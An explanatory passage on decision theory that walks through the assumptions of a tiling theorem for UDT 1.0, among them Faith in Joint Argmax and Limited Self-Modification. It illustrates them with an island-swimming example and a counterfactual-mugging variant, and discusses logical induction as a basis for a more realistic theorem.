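| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best later response, chosen separately, is also part of the best pair of responses. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Knowing only that the later response will be part of the best pair, the agent expects at least as much utility as if it knew which response that was. |

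The agent on the island shows how these work together. Suppose it can fit a device before jumping that will force it to swim. It gives some chance to jumping, so swimming is the better response to being in the water, both separately and as part of a pair. The proof compares the device with an ordinary jump:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, fitting the device and jumping is worth the same as pretending to fit it and jumping, given that the agent will swim. Both are worth 1.
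2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of responses without a device, which is to jump and then swim.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, jumping is worth at least as much if the agent knows only that its response in the water will be part of the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that response is the one UDT 1.0 selects in the water.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain to follow UDT 1.0. An ordinary jump is therefore worth at least 1, and the device adds nothing.

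Knowledge of Decision Procedure explains some of the agent's trust. The agent could learn its decision rule by reading its own program, and it can then rely on its later self without predicting every action, as the Vingean principle requires. The assumption is still demanding, because the agent must be certain that nothing will interfere with the rule, and a robot that works near strong radiation can't justify that certainty.

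Action Coordination rules out problems like the two buttons, where the agent has a good reason to change. It is mainly a condition on the decision problem, although the agent must also be certain that the condition holds. Limited Self-Modification only restricts which changes the theorem covers.

Of the five assumptions, Faith in Joint Argmax comes closest to assuming the conclusion. Suppose the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 but hasn't worked out what the rule will select in the water, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer is to swim. An ordinary jump is then worth 0.4, staying is worth 0.5 and jumping with the device is worth 1, so the agent wants the device. The other four assumptions can hold in this case. The agent could easily work out the answer in such a simple problem, but it might not be able to in a harder one.

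Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because it requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice.

If the agent slightly distrusts its later self, this does little harm to a single decision. If it is 99% confident that the rule will select swimming, the device is worth only 0.01 to it. More generally, if its estimate in step 3 is too low by at most ε, the rest of the proof still shows that a modification can't look better by more than ε.

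Guaranteeing many later decisions at once can raise the value of jumping much more than guaranteeing one. Suppose the crossing takes 100 strokes and the agent is 0.99 confident of making each one, independently of the others. A device that guaranteed one stroke would raise the value of jumping by less than 0.004, while a device that guaranteed all 100 would raise it from 0.37 to 1. The theorem doesn't cover the second device, because Limited Self-Modification excludes it.

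Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax this restriction considerably but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience could never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, because new ones would keep appearing forever.

Faith in Joint Argmax also allows the agent to be overconfident about its later choices. Suppose the robot at the nuclear site wrongly believes that it will always follow its rule. It could modify itself to stay out of the radioactive rooms, for a value of 0. But it values a visit at 1 because it expects to carry the waste out, so it keeps its design and loses 1.5 per visit on average. A tiling theorem shows that an agent won't want to change its later choices, but not that those choices will be good.

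An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep as an appendix, has a stronger coordination requirement, that no response the agent learns about, good or bad, can change which response is best elsewhere. The newer version requires only that the best separate response be part of the best pair, but it also requires the agent to have faith in a joint calculation of both responses.

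Both versions also require the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this with a framework that Christiano and others developed for self-referential probabilities. No realistic computer could use that framework, so the resulting theorem would still describe an idealised agent.

### Can thinking count as evidence?

Demski and colleagues want to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, which allows for limited computing power. But an updateless agent judges its policies by its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent would need a way to use what it later learns by thinking.

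A variation on counterfactual mugging illustrates the desired behaviour. Omega uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. The payments are still $10 after heads and $100 after tails.

If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, the agent should pay only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine practice tosses, that probability is 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses it might have shown, the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw.

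An updateless agent can therefore act on evidence when doing so doesn't damage its prospects elsewhere. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but it isn't clear what would count as an observation, because thinking may change the agent's whole set of probabilities rather than give it a single new fact.

An agent that uses logical induction can't plan a response to such an observation. On any given day, it has probabilities for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all these probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences, so the agent has no probability for it.

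In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a version called Bayesian Logical Induction. It assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change of belief counts as an update by Bayes' rule. But the construction still allows an agent to be certain that its probabilities won't change tomorrow, in which case it would have given any change a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues think the proposal needs further rules to connect the agent's beliefs about long sentences with its more reliable beliefs about short ones. They conjecture that such rules would make a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 possible, but they haven't proved it.

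Another idea is to let different instances of the agent communicate. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) credits the suggestion to Garrabrant and reports that his own first sketch of a proof was wrong.

A later essay, *coherent care*, argues that we should judge a decision rule only on problems where the agent's beliefs match what happens, including its own actions. The agent need not be able to inspect its own reasoning, but it should learn about its behaviour over time. The essay concedes that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this, and suggests that theories of learning may have to provide a more realistic standard. Such learning could replace some of the faith in the third theorem with evidence from past choices. It would not help the agent on the island, because that agent has never been in the water.
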